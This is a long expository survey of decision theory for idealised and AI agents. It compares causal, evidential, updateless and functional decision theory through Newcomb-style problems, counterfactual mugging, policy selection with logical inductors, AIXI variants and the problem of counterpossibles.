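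Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, defends a form of CDT on which the buyer should use his beliefs at the moment of choice, not those he had before deliberating. As soon as he leans towards box 1, he becomes confident that box 1 is empty and box 2 is full, so he starts to lean towards box 2 instead. He also cannot settle on refusing to buy, since both boxes would then probably be full. Schwarz argues that the buyer should remain undecided and let the indecision resolve itself. If the seller cannot predict how it will resolve, the buyer makes a profit on average, does better than the evidential buyer and has no reason to pay on Monday.

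If she can foresee it, no choice is stable. Schwarz finds it plausible that refusing is still better than buying, but would also understand someone who held that rationality gives no guidance here. On the second view, paying $0.20 is a sensible precaution for a buyer who knows that she tends to act foolishly on Tuesdays. This reply is reasonable, but it gives very little guidance to someone designing a predictable machine.

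Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest another repair, in which the buyer uses several probability distributions and judges each option by the distribution that makes it look worst. Each box is probably empty under one of these distributions, so he buys neither, and he can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The drawback is that he no longer has a single degree of belief about what is in each box.

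Schwarz is more troubled by a case from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. An agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next box and a debt of $100 in the one before. Suppose the agent has taken A. If it expects to keep A, B probably contains $100 and swapping would gain it $40. If it expects to swap, A probably contains the debt, and losing $60 is better than losing $100. So a causal agent always swaps and ends up $60 poorer, while an evidential agent keeps its box and breaks even. Schwarz defends the causal agent the way two-boxers defend themselves in Newcomb's problem, by arguing that the predictor gave it a worse box to begin with.

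### Agents inside the world they predict

Logical inductors are one way to study the agents described in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), which are part of their environment and so must reason about themselves as physical parts of it. More recent work starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a general learning agent. AIXI considers every environment that a program could generate and gives more weight to simpler ones. It treats its own actions as coming from outside the environment and does not consider that the environment might be running it too.

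Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the most direct repair, "joint AIXI", which predicts its acts and its observations as a single sequence. Let h be the history so far, a the act under consideration, wᵢ the starting weight of program i, νᵢ(h, a) the probability that program i gives to the history followed by the act, and ξ(h, a) the weighted total over all programs. When the agent considers a, program i gets the weight:

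wᵢ(h, a) = wᵢ × νᵢ(h, a) / ξ(h, a)

When the agent acts, programs that predicted the act gain weight, so the act is evidence about what kind of world the agent lives in. Wyeth and Hutter recognise this as a form of EDT. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a framework for several learning agents that predict one another, deliberately adopts the same rule. A causal version would update its beliefs about the world only on what it perceives, not on its own actions.

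The choice between the two rules matters less if the agent assumes from the start that its policy and its environment are independent, as the Self-AIXI design does. Wyeth and Hutter show that conditioning on an act then does not change the weights of the possible environments, and that the predictions match those of ordinary AIXI up to a constant factor. An agent whose prior allows for copies or simulations of itself cannot assume this independence.

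Predicting its own acts can also keep an agent from learning its environment. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment that repeats the agent's last act back to it as a reward of 0 or 1. For some sequences of acts, joint AIXI's predictor never fully learns this rule, because it has to predict the acts as well as the rewards. Rescaling its probabilities so that they add up to one fixes the problem for every deterministic environment. The problematic sequences come from an imagined adversary, and whether joint AIXI would ever produce one by its own choices is an open question.

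Wyeth and Hutter have a higher opinion of "reflective" AIXI, which Fallenstein, Soares and others developed at MIRI. It gives the agent and the programs it considers access to the same special oracle, so the agent can also predict itself. The agent then has no reason to regard its own actions as an adversary's. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, which Wyeth and Hutter consider a serious limitation because it leaves unclear how such an agent would reason about improving itself.

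## Choosing whole policies by conditional expected utility

Some of the evidential agents described so far do badly because they choose late. The blackmailed agent has already read the letter, and Demski's logical-inductor agent already knows how likely it is to take one box. Some defenders of EDT therefore keep its formula but apply it earlier. Before observing anything, the agent scores each policy π, which fixes an act for every observation it might make:

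V(π) = Σ P(o | π) × u(o)

Here P is the agent's *prior*, the probabilities it starts with. The agent picks the policy with the highest score and then follows it, whatever it observes. It never scores acts with updated probabilities, which is why this approach is called *updateless decision theory* (UDT). The formula above is the evidential form of UDT, but some versions replace the conditional probabilities with counterfactual ones.

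An agent using this method refuses the XOR blackmailer because no policy changes the probability of the disaster. With the earlier numbers, V(pay if asked) = −1.01 and V(refuse) = −0.02.

### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual mugging* is a harder test. Vladimir Nesov introduced it in March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent knows all this and then learns that the coin landed tails.

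An ordinary evidential agent updates on tails. Paying then scores −100 and refusing scores 0, so it refuses, as a causal agent does. An updateless agent compares the two policies from before the toss:

V(pay on tails) = 0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × (−100) = 4,950

V(refuse on tails) = 0

So it pays. If the predictor is equally likely to be wrong about payers and refusers, paying is the better policy whenever she is right more than 50.5% of the time.

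Many people who would take one box in Newcomb's problem hesitate to pay here. A one-boxer expects to leave with a million dollars, but an agent that pays after tails knows that it is giving up $100 for nothing, because it would have received the $10,000 only if the coin had landed heads.

### From single acts to policies

Five months after Nesov's puzzle, Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* offered a general rule under which the agent pays. Dai writes the case as a short program with one branch for each side of the coin. One branch runs the agent's code, and the other runs the predictor's forecast of that code's output. The agent chooses the output with the best average result over both branches. Even after learning how the coin landed, it does not set the probability of the other branch to zero.

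Dai's agent can still learn from experience. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and the agent is scored on how accurately it gives the probability that the next ball will be red. The best rule gives 1/2 for the first ball and, if that ball is red, 4/9 for the second, as ordinary updating would. The two approaches agree here because the agent's answer after one series of draws doesn't affect its score after any other.

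A comment under Dai's post reaches a similar rule from the programmer's perspective. The machine should return the output its programmer would have listed for that input, given unlimited time to write a table of the best output for every possible input. A programmer who thought counterfactual mugging was likely would enter "pay" under tails, because that entry has an expected value of $4,950 when the table is written.

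Dai's 2009 rule chose one output at a time, and in 2010 Dai found a case where it fails. Someone copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy must choose A or B without communicating, and each gets $10 if their choices differ. Copy 1 considers what would follow if it chose A. If the other copy would also choose A, both get nothing. If the other copy would choose B, then it would also choose A if copy 1 chose B, so A and B look equally good to both copies, and both may choose A. Dai's remedy was to compare complete tables of inputs and outputs, of which there are four here. Both copies pick the same table, such as "1 chooses A, 2 chooses B", and each makes the choice listed for its number.

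### Conditioning on "if I see this, I do that"

Computing V(π) requires the probability of each outcome given a policy. A prior over what the agent will see and do does not obviously determine these probabilities. To evaluate the policy of doing a when it sees s, the agent has to condition on "if I see s, I do a" without assuming that it sees s.

The simplest method is to rule out the one case that conflicts with the policy, in which the agent sees s and does something else, and then rescale the remaining probabilities. Demski's *The Happy Dance Problem* shows why this fails. An agent has a 50% chance of receiving $1,000. If it gets the money, it can do a happy dance, but the embarrassment is as bad for it as losing $100. The agent expects to dance 80% of the time if it gets the money. Dancing doesn't affect whether it gets the money, so the agent should plan not to dance. But ruling out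 "money and no dance" removes only a small part of the probability that it gets the money, while ruling out "money and dance" removes most of it. The method therefore favours planning to dance, with an expected value of $400, over planning not to, with an expected value of $167.

Garrabrant (2017), in *Conditioning on Conditionals*, proposes a different method. Call the prior P and the new probabilities Q. Garrabrant measures how far Q is from P by a standard quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

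D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × log(P(i) / Q(i))

The sum runs over all the possible cases i. Among all the distributions in which the agent does a with probability x if it sees s, Garrabrant takes the one with the smallest divergence, and then lets x approach 1. For any event X, the result works out as:

Q(X) = P(X and not s) + P(s) × P(X | s and a)

The agent leaves the probability of seeing s alone, and changes only what happens if it does see s. In the dance problem, this gives the right answer:

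| | No money | Money, no dance | Money and dance | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | |
| Simple method, dance | 0.556 | 0 | 0.444 | $400 |
| Simple method, don't dance | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0 | $167 |
| Garrabrant's method, dance | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | $450 |
| Garrabrant's method, don't dance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | $500 |

This repair has a serious drawback, because the agent now refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. The first term in the formula for Q is the same whichever act the agent considers, so the agent ranks its acts just as an ordinary evidential agent would after seeing s. Garrabrant notes a similar difficulty in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where an agent that cannot change the probability of what it sees has no reason to leave the small box behind.

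Garrabrant suggests treating the predictor's simulation as a second instance of the agent and conditioning on the acts of both at once. The simulated agent's act can then change what the real agent is likely to see. Garrabrant finds this unsatisfying because it requires the agent to know in advance where all its copies are.

*The Happy Dance Problem* reports a later idea of Garrabrant's, which adds facts about what the agent's code would do on inputs it may never receive. "If I saw money, I would dance" can then be true even in a world where the agent gets no money. In the dance problem, this fact is unrelated to whether the agent gets the money, so the agent decides not to dance. In the transparent-box problem, what the agent would do is related to getting the money because the predictor has examined the code, so the agent takes one box. The method gives the right answer to both problems,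 but only if the prior already includes how the agent's policy relates to everything else. Demski admits it is unclear where the agent would get this information.

### Two ways to extend EDT over time

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, find two ways to extend EDT to a series of choices. When an evidential agent predicts its next observation, it can condition on its next act alone or on its whole future policy. CDT has only one extension, because a causal agent intervenes on its future acts and so learns nothing from them about the hidden state of the world.

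The two evidential versions differ in Newcomb's problem when the agent is first offered a look inside the box. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the policy of looking and then taking one box whatever is inside has an expected value of $500,000 under the version that conditions on the next act and $990,000 under the version that conditions on the policy.

Even so, neither version chooses to look. Everitt and colleagues require that the agent still want to follow its plan at each later step, and after looking, both versions would prefer to take both boxes. Neither version is updateless, because each updates on what it sees and then chooses again. An updateless agent could look, still take one box, and expect the same $990,000 as if it had not looked.

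In another of their examples, the two versions act differently. Half of all agents have a parasite that attracts them to cats, and they will lose 10 unless they see a doctor, who charges 4. An agent that skips the doctor is certain to meet a kitten if it is healthy, but has only a 20% chance of meeting one if it is infected. Petting the kitten is worth 1, but infected agents pet kittens 80% of the time and healthy ones only 20%, so petting is evidence of infection and both versions of EDT would leave the kitten alone. The version that conditions on its next act values skipping the doctor at −4.3, so it sees the doctor. The version that conditions on its policy treats the fact that it would not pet a kitten as evidence that it is healthy. It values skipping the doctor at −3.5, so it doesn't go.

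This result is fragile, because Everitt and colleagues condition on a policy by striking out every history that conflicts with it. In their model, an infected agent that meets no kitten still makes a meaningless second choice, and conditioning removes half of these histories because they contain the "wrong" choice. Without that second choice, skipping the doctor would score about −5.1 for the second version, and both versions would see the doctor. The general distinction between the two extensions does not depend on this example, but the example shows how strongly an agent's decision can depend on the way it conditions on a policy.

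### Choosing before thinking for long

An agent can also learn too much by calculating. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging replaces the coin with a distant digit of π, where even means heads and odd means tails. An agent that computes the digit and finds it odd may refuse to pay, although it would have agreed to the deal beforehand. To pay, it must set aside a mathematical fact it already knows. This is called *logical updatelessness*. An ordinary prior does not help, because it already assigns probability 1 to the digit's true value.

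Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) proposes a method for agents that use logical inductors. In round n, the agent first runs its inductor only up to an early day f(n), which might be the logarithm of n. It uses that day's prices to estimate its expected utility conditional on each policy in a set. Each policy is a program that takes the much better informed prices of day n as input and outputs an act. The agent runs the policy with the highest estimate, except that it sometimes picks one at random to explore.

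If the digit of π is too hard to compute by day f(n), its early prices are much like those for a coin toss, and the agent eventually learns to pay. An agent using this method also takes one box against a predictor who has less computing power than the agent. The early inductor does not yet know the prediction, and if the predictor has time to simulate the choice of policy, a policy of taking one box leads her to fill the box. An agent that chose late could work out the prediction exactly and would then take both boxes.

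The results depend on choosing f well, and Demski has no principled way to do so. A slowly growing f lets the agent disregard more of what it will later work out, but then its early beliefs take longer to become sensible. Demski gives the example of an agent whose creator will run it only if it will predictably plant flowers. Planting them is a chore, but the agent would rather do it than never exist. To choose correctly, it has to settle on its policy before it can tell that it exists, and it might be able to tell from any sensory input.

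In the comments, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested adding a middle stage, in which a moderately informed inductor decides how to use the best informed one. Martín Soto, who later worked on the problem with Demski, replied that extra stages may help in practice but don't resolve the dilemma. Beliefs are too early if they have taken in too little information and too late if they have taken in too much. To choose the right moment, an agent would already need to know which information it should ignore. Demski thinks either mistake could be serious, because an agent that chooses too early might give up control to beings that do not exist, and one that chooses too late might miss chances to cooperate.

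Demski calls the method "a dirty trick" that gives little insight into why it works. It also fixes the policy permanently, whereas researchers would like an agent that can keep reconsidering its policy without regretting its earlier choices. Demski expects the method to fail at Troll Bridge because, however slowly f grows, the early inductor will eventually find the proof that crossing is bad. Demski had not checked that argument in detail, and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted it.

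By May 2018, the post *Doubts about Updatelessness* had questioned whether complete updatelessness about mathematics is achievable. *Two Types of Updatelessness* suggests dividing the problem into two kinds of cases. In "all-upside" cases, an agent gains by choosing early however things turn out, and the post argues that a cleaner method with good guarantees may be possible. In "mixed-upside" cases, such as counterfactual mugging, the agent accepts a loss in one situation for a gain in another. These cases seem to need compromises such as policy selection.

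Another option is for an agent to disregard its observations but not its calculations. A commenter on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) defends this option because it never discourages an agent from thinking clearly. Such an agent pays when the predictor tosses a coin, but not when the predictor uses a digit of π that the agent has already computed. The commenter accepts that loss because deals about digits of π seem unlikely to be common.

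Soto worries that the line between calculation and observation may not be sharp, and that other agents may refuse to respect it if they can gain by committing before they have thought things through. The commenter did not see why the second worry was a problem for an agent that does respect the line. This compromise gives up some of UDT's advantages, but it spares the agent from paying for the sake of a world in which arithmetic is different.

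An agent that agrees to disregard the digit still has to decide for how long. One suggestion in the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* is that the agent should stop honouring the deal on the day it would have discovered the digit if the predictor had never appeared.

### Why obey a prior the agent no longer holds?

The agent in counterfactual mugging knows that the coin landed tails. Its prior gave heads a probability of one half only because it had not yet seen the coin, and it is strange to base a decision on less information than the agent has. The usual defence of paying is that the agent's earlier self would have wanted it to pay, but an agent that cares only about what actually happens can accept this and still see no reason to pay now.

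In the comments on Soto's post, Yudkowsky defends updatelessness as a way to avoid being made worse off by learning. He takes learning to mean responding to new information as one's past self would have wanted. An ordinary evidential agent might keep Newcomb's box closed or block a blackmailer's emails, but an updateless agent has no reason to do either. Someone else could still punish it for learning, but he thinks the punisher would have to lose something too.

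In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz gives the same reply that two-boxers give in Newcomb's problem, that some situations reward people for being irrational. On this view, the $4,950 shows that it pays to be *disposed* to hand over the $100, but it does not show whether handing it over is rational once the coin has landed.

Before the toss, an ordinary evidential agent would pay up to $4,950 to bind itself to paying on tails. If it cannot bind itself, it will refuse to pay on tails, and so it gets nothing if the coin lands heads. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that a disaster does not count against a decision rule if it befalls only agents that cannot bind themselves. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) argues that this principle has surprising implications for other disputes in decision theory and suggests rejecting it.

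An agent can also avoid inconsistency without being updateless. A "sophisticated" planner predicts what it will later want to do and plans around it. It foresees that it will refuse to pay on tails, so it doesn't plan to pay and never departs from its plan. Dai replies that such a planner would turn itself into an agent that pays if it could rewrite itself before the toss, so it does not endorse its own way of choosing. Demski, with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, has since sketched conditions under which agents that use several versions of UDT would keep their properties over time. But Dai's reply is not decisive for someone who sees nothing wrong with wanting to bind one's future self.

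The updateless agent also depends heavily on its prior, because it keeps following the policy it chose using that prior, whatever it later learns. In counterfactual mugging, paying is the better policy for any agent whose prior probability of heads was above 1/101. If the prior was badly wrong about which coins, predictors or offers the agent would meet, later evidence corrects the agent's beliefs but not its policy. A policy can include instructions for what to do on discovering such a mistake, but the agent uses the same prior to decide whether to include them.

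Soto thinks this is especially serious when several updateless agents meet. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. An agent that expects its opponent to respond to its policy does best to choose "never swerve", but if both agents reason like this, they crash. Each would have done better to let its choice depend on what it learned about the other, but an agent that does this can be exploited by one that does not. Soto argues that any rule for how much an agent's choices should depend on new information must rely on prior beliefs, and that agents with different priors may fail to coordinate.

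According to Soto, Yudkowsky expects superintelligent agents to be clever enough to avoid such collisions. Soto replies that intelligence does not make avoiding them easier in the way it makes beating a human at Go easier. Smarter agents may find better ways to coordinate, but they also find better ways to get a larger share for themselves.

### When the prior contains the correlation

Choosing a policy in advance solves XOR blackmail because the misleading correlation appears only after the letter arrives. It makes no difference for Demski's robots because they observe nothing before they choose, and so a policy is just an act. Smoking is linked to being on the hunter's list from the beginning, because both depend on the robot's utility function.

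A fixed prior could preserve mistakes that experience would remove. One reader of *The Happy Dance Problem* objected that an updateless agent would never dance, so it should not expect to dance 80% of the time. Demski had made the same kind of complaint about the smoking lesion, but replied that the earlier argument concerned agents that learn, which should not go on misjudging their own behaviour. UDT's prior stays the same, so it is not guaranteed to be right about the agent.

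Building accurate self-knowledge into the prior may not be enough either. Suppose the agent is certain from the start that it will dance if it gets the money. Under the simple method of conditioning, a policy of not dancing then rules out every case in which it gets the money, so it dances, as it expected. If it is instead certain that it won't dance, it doesn't, for the same reason. The designer could pick the better of the two priors, but Demski doubts that this would work in general.

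### Later doubts, and policies as commitments

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai lists seven open problems and is unsure whether UDT is on the right track. Some concern how to disregard logical facts and how agents can avoid racing to commit first. Another is that UDT's utility function scores whole histories of the world, which leaves no room for an agent to care especially about itself, as humans seem to.

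Another problem on the list involves a population of mostly UDT agents and a few causal agents. Random pairs of agents play the prisoner's dilemma once, without knowing which kind of opponent they have. With the payoffs used earlier and 99% UDT agents, the UDT agents cooperate and average 1.98, while the causal agents defect and average 2.98. The UDT agents still do better than the 1 they would each get if everyone defected. But a causal agent in this population has no reason to adopt UDT, which makes it harder to present UDT as a clear improvement on CDT.

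One response treats updateless policies as commitments rather than as accounts of which act is rational at each moment. The agent resolves once, in general terms, to act from now on as it would have wanted to bind itself to act. Both evidential and causal agents have reason to make this resolution before they meet a predictor. An agent that has made it pays the $100 after tails because it keeps its resolutions, and it can agree with Schwarz that refusing would leave it better off now. The proposal also fits how a developer would build such an agent, since the code is written before the agent meets any predictor.

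A resolution of this kind covers less than UDT does. If an agent already knows that the digit of π is odd when it makes its resolution, it has no reason to include a deal that pays only if the digit is even. An updateless agent would still accept the deal if it judged it as though it didn't know the digit. Making the resolution earlier would cover more deals, but Soto points out that the agent would then be binding itself before it had thought much about anything, and might make a bad commitment.

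## What makes two similar agents' decisions depend on each other

An evidential agent cooperates with its copy because its own choice is evidence of what the copy will choose. In functional decision theory (FDT), which researchers at MIRI developed as an alternative to both EDT and CDT, the agent cooperates because it and its copy compute the same function, so a single output determines what both of them do. The two accounts agree about a deterministic copy but can disagree about agents that are only roughly alike, or whose choices match for some unrelated reason.

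### Choosing the output of a function

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats an agent's decision procedure as a mathematical function that takes the agent's beliefs, goals and observations as input and outputs an act. The agent should ask which output would have the best results, given that everything else computing the function will give the same output. *Cheating Death in Damascus* puts this as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) likewise has the agent count the effects of every instance of its algorithm.

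Call the function f and the agent's observations x. FDT then scores an act a by:

W(a) = Σ P(o | do(f(x) = a)) × u(o)

CDT intervenes on a physical act, do(a), while FDT intervenes on a mathematical fact, the value of f for the input x. Whatever depends on that fact changes with it, including the acts of copies and the forecasts of good predictors, and everything else keeps its earlier probability.

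Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*, and they count ordinary causal dependence as a special case. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator shows, her note depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. If a calculator on the far side of the universe is working on the same sum, both calculators depend subjunctively on that sum, even if their makers discovered arithmetic independently. But if the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other, because the Tokyo calculator would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

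### EDT, CDT and FDT on one diagram

MacDermott and colleagues compare the three theories with *mechanised causal graphs*, which add to an ordinary causal graph a node for the mechanism behind each variable. The mechanism behind a decision is the agent's policy, and the mechanism behind a prediction is the predictor's method. For Newcomb's problem, the graph looks like this:

```
policy ───────> predictor's method ───────> prediction
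  │                                             │
  v                                             v
decision ──────────────────────────────────> payoff
```

An evidential agent conditions on the decision. The decision is evidence about the policy, and the policy affects the prediction, so the probability that the opaque box is full differs between the two acts. A causal agent sets the decision and cuts the arrow from the policy to the decision, so the probability is the same for both acts. An FDT agent sets the policy, so the decision and the prediction change together.

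Newcomb's problem doesn't require an unusual notion of causation, because the agent's policy physically affects the prediction. A causal agent that intervened on its policy instead of its act would take one box. The prisoner's dilemma against a copy does require an unusual notion of causation. Both machines run the same source code, which produces a policy in each. Changing the policy in one machine doesn't physically affect the other, so an agent that considers only physical effects still defects. To recommend cooperation, FDT needs a *logical* intervention, which changes what the source code produces wherever it runs.

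FDT also differs from ordinary EDT and CDT in being updateless. MacDermott and colleagues therefore sort the theories in two ways, by how they weigh an option and by whether they update on observations first:

| | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem, both boxes transparent | Prisoner's dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
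| FDT with updating | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

Updateless EDT and FDT give the same answers throughout, including in one of Yudkowsky and Soares's main arguments for FDT, a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take them to town only if she expects them to pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Ordinary evidential and causal agents would not pay once they were safely in town, so she usually leaves them behind. FDT agents would pay, so they usually get the ride, but so would an evidential agent that chose its policy in advance. Finding out what the idea of a shared function adds therefore requires cases where updating makes no difference.

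### How far one choice shifts another

The prisoner's dilemma provides a convenient measure, with the payoffs used earlier (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, 3 and 0 if only one defects). Write C and D for the agent's cooperating and defecting, and c for the other player's cooperating. Then:

V(C) = 2 × P(c | C)

V(D) = 1 + 2 × P(c | D)

So the agent should cooperate if P(c | C) − P(c | D) is more than 0.5. Call this difference the *shift*. An evidential agent calculates it from conditional probabilities, and an FDT agent from interventions on f. For a causal agent it is always zero. In the cases below, the two accounts give these shifts (for the predictor, in the probability that the box is full):

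| The other party | Evidential shift | Functional shift |
|---|---|---|
| Exact deterministic copy | 1 | 1 |
| Exact copy, where both randomise separately and know their strategy | 0 | 1 |
| Copy edited to defect in one case in ten | 0.9 | 0.9, or 0 if the edit makes it a different function |
| Simple device set by a dial that also influences the agent | 0.8, or 0 once the agent has read the dial | 0 |
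| Predictor who goes by eye colour | 0.98, or 0 once the agent knows its eye colour | 0 |

**Exact copies.** Suppose a deterministic AI system and its copy are in identical rooms, light-years apart. Each can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. Each also has a whiteboard, and whatever one writes, the other writes too, even if both want the boards to differ. A causal agent that gives its copy a 1% chance of sending the money values sending at $10,000 and taking at $11,000. But the $10,000 estimate is wrong, because an agent that sends the money is certain to receive $1,000,000 from its copy.

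A functional decision theorist can say that one algorithm controls both systems and that neither system controls the other. On this view, each system seems to control a machine light-years away only if "I" has to refer to one particular machine. An evidentialist can leave open what "I" refers to, since each system can learn the other's choice from its own.

The accounts come apart if the copies make their own random draws. Suppose each cooperates with probability q and knows q. As Demski's proof about self-knowledge implies, an evidential agent's act then tells it nothing more about its copy, so it defects. An FDT agent asks which q the function should output. Both copies will use that q, so the average payoff to each is:

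2q² + 3q(1 − q) + (1 − q)² = 1 + q

The best output is q = 1, so the agent cooperates. It can reason this way even if it knows its own strategy. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about an FDT agent that is nearly sure it will take one box, and so nearly sure that the box is full. When it considers taking both boxes, it imagines the function giving that output and the predictor foreseeing it. An evidential agent could also reach 1 + q, but only if it treated its strategy as undecided.

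**Near copies.** Suppose someone edits the copy's code so that in one case in ten it ignores its calculation and defects. If the agent can't tell which case it is in, the copy cooperates 90% of the time if f outputs "cooperate" and never if f outputs "defect". The shift is 0.9 and both accounts favour cooperation. Strictly, though, the edited program computes a different function. If only identical functions depend on each other, the edit lowers the functional shift from 1 to 0, which is hard to believe. *Cheating Death in Damascus* accepts that a decent approximation of an agent should still vary with it, and that FDT therefore needs a theory of similarity between algorithms, which does not yet exist.

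One reply is that two agents' decisions can depend on each other even if the agents share only a small part of their programs. Two hunters may each do better by hunting a stag together than by catching a hare alone. They can both work this out by the same short calculation, so their choices match, even though they would probably draw different pictures if asked to make a child laugh. Editing the part of a program that draws pictures therefore leaves the shift at 1, while editing the part that compares payoffs may not. This helps to locate the dependence, but it doesn't show how much of it survives an edit to the relevant part.

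An evidential agent can use a match rate instead, if it has seen enough programs with similar edits. But it must also decide which programs are similar enough to include in the statistics. The lack of a theory of similarity is a problem for both accounts, though the evidential agent can at least express its uncertainty as a probability.

**Correlation without a shared computation.** Now suppose the other player is a simple device that cooperates or defects according to a dial. The same dial influences the agent's decisions, and the records of similar pairs show a match rate of 90%. An evidential agent that can't see the dial cooperates, as it would with any player that matches it this often. An FDT agent defects, because the device does not compute f. If the evidential agent can read the dial, its choice is no longer evidence about the device, and it defects too. (As with the smoking lesion,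 the records would have to come from agents that choose in some other way.)

*Cheating Death in Damascus* discusses a case of this sort from James Joyce. Someone can try to improve life in their country by shooting a tyrant. Hitting him is worth 10, and missing is worth −30. A lesion, which 20% of people have, steadies their nerves but makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit. Two thirds of the people who shoot therefore have the lesion, so an evidential agent that knows only these statistics values shooting at about −16.7 and doesn't shoot.

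The case is harder to describe for an FDT agent. Because f is a mathematical function, the lesion can't change what it outputs for a given input, so the lesion has to affect the act by some other route. In one version, some people have a built-in routine that makes them shoot or hold fire regardless of what their calculation recommends, and the lesion affects which routine they have. Everyone else acts on their calculation and is no more likely than average to have the lesion. For them, the expected value of shooting is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so f should output "shoot".

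An evidentialist can give the same advice to an agent that knows its calculation determines what it does, because the probability of the lesion is then 0.2 whether or not the agent shoots. An evidential agent that isn't sure of this could still treat itself as choosing the conclusion of the calculation rather than the movement of its finger. It would then ignore the people whose calculation makes no difference, much as the FDT agent does.

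**Prediction from a surface trait.** In another example from *Cheating Death in Damascus*, 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent takes both boxes because the prediction doesn't depend on the output of its decision function. An evidential agent that knows it has blue eyes also takes both, since the opaque box is empty whatever it does.

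Evidential and FDT agents disagree if they don't know their eye colour. Suppose half of all people have blue eyes, and 99% of the rest take one box. An evidential agent expects $990,000 from one box and $11,000 from both, so it takes one. An FDT agent expects $500,000 from one box and $501,000 from both, so it takes both. The evidential agent would also take both if it saw its eyes in a mirror. It can foresee this, and if looking is not itself evidence of eye colour, it expects only $501,000 from looking. It would therefore pay up to $489,000 to avoid the mirror. Functional theorists have this sort of behaviour in mind when they object that correlation is not control.

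### A habit that EDT cannot correct

Yudkowsky and Soares press the objection with a simpler choice, between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes the agent do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done, and it then has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. An evidential agent that nearly always takes the $1 takes the $100 only when a ray has struck it. It therefore correctly expects taking the $100 to leave it $900 worse off, and keeps taking the $1. A causal or functional agent ignores this correlation and takes the $100.

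EDT doesn't force the agent into this habit. An evidential agent that nearly always takes the $100 will associate taking the $1 with cosmic rays, so it has no reason to change either. But EDT gives an agent with the bad habit no way to break it, even though nothing prevents the agent from taking the $100.

An evidential agent can avoid this problem by conditioning on the conclusion of its calculation instead of on its act. Given that the calculation concludes "take the $100", a cosmic ray is as unlikely as ever, so the agent can expect about $100. This remedy borrows the idea from functional decision theory that an agent chooses an output, but it keeps ordinary conditional probabilities.

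### When do two machines compute the same function?

Evidentialists can reply that the functional account depends on two things nobody has defined. One is what it takes for two physical systems to compute the same function. For example, a chip might output a high voltage only when both of its input voltages are high. It computes "and" if a high voltage stands for "true", but "or" if a high voltage stands for "false". Whether an agent and a predictor compute the same function may likewise depend on how one interprets their internal states. Two systems also don't compute the same function just because they give the same answer. A program that always cooperates gives the same answer as a cooperative reasoner, but it would still cooperate if the reasoner defected.

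One proposed test is to imagine a designer choosing the agent's source code. A correlation counts as dependence only if it would survive that choice. A predictor who reads or simulates the code passes, because her forecast would follow whatever code the designer chose. The eye-colour predictor, the dial and the lesion all fail. The test is useful and needs only ordinary causation, but it doesn't settle the case of a separate copy, which passes if the designer's choice applies to both machines but not if it applies to only one.

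MacDermott and colleagues describe a related difficulty in learning about these dependencies. One can estimate the probabilities that EDT uses by watching similar agents and recording their acts and outcomes. For CDT, one can assign acts to such agents at random. But reprogramming one machine doesn't change its twin, so no comparable experiment shows what would happen if their shared code produced a different policy everywhere. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent could learn what it needs to know. Yudkowsky and Soares also call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

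### Supposing that a mathematical truth is false

The other undefined notion is what would follow if the function gave a different output. If f(x) is in fact "one box", it could not have been "both boxes", just as 2 + 2 could not have been 5. To compare the options, an FDT agent must therefore consider a *counterpossible*, a supposition that could not be true. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT's main drawback relative to CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles.

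Schwarz, who reviewed their paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) why he doubts that this gap is minor. When mathematicians suppose something false, as in a proof that there is no largest prime, they accept whatever follows from it, including contradictions. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so by that standard, if f had output "both boxes", the opaque box would have been empty and would also have held a million dollars.

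An agent might block these inferences, but Schwarz thinks its probabilities would then be incoherent, because it would be certain of basic arithmetic and also of something that arithmetic rules out. He also asks whether the function's outputs for other problems would change. If they did, the agent might choose an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

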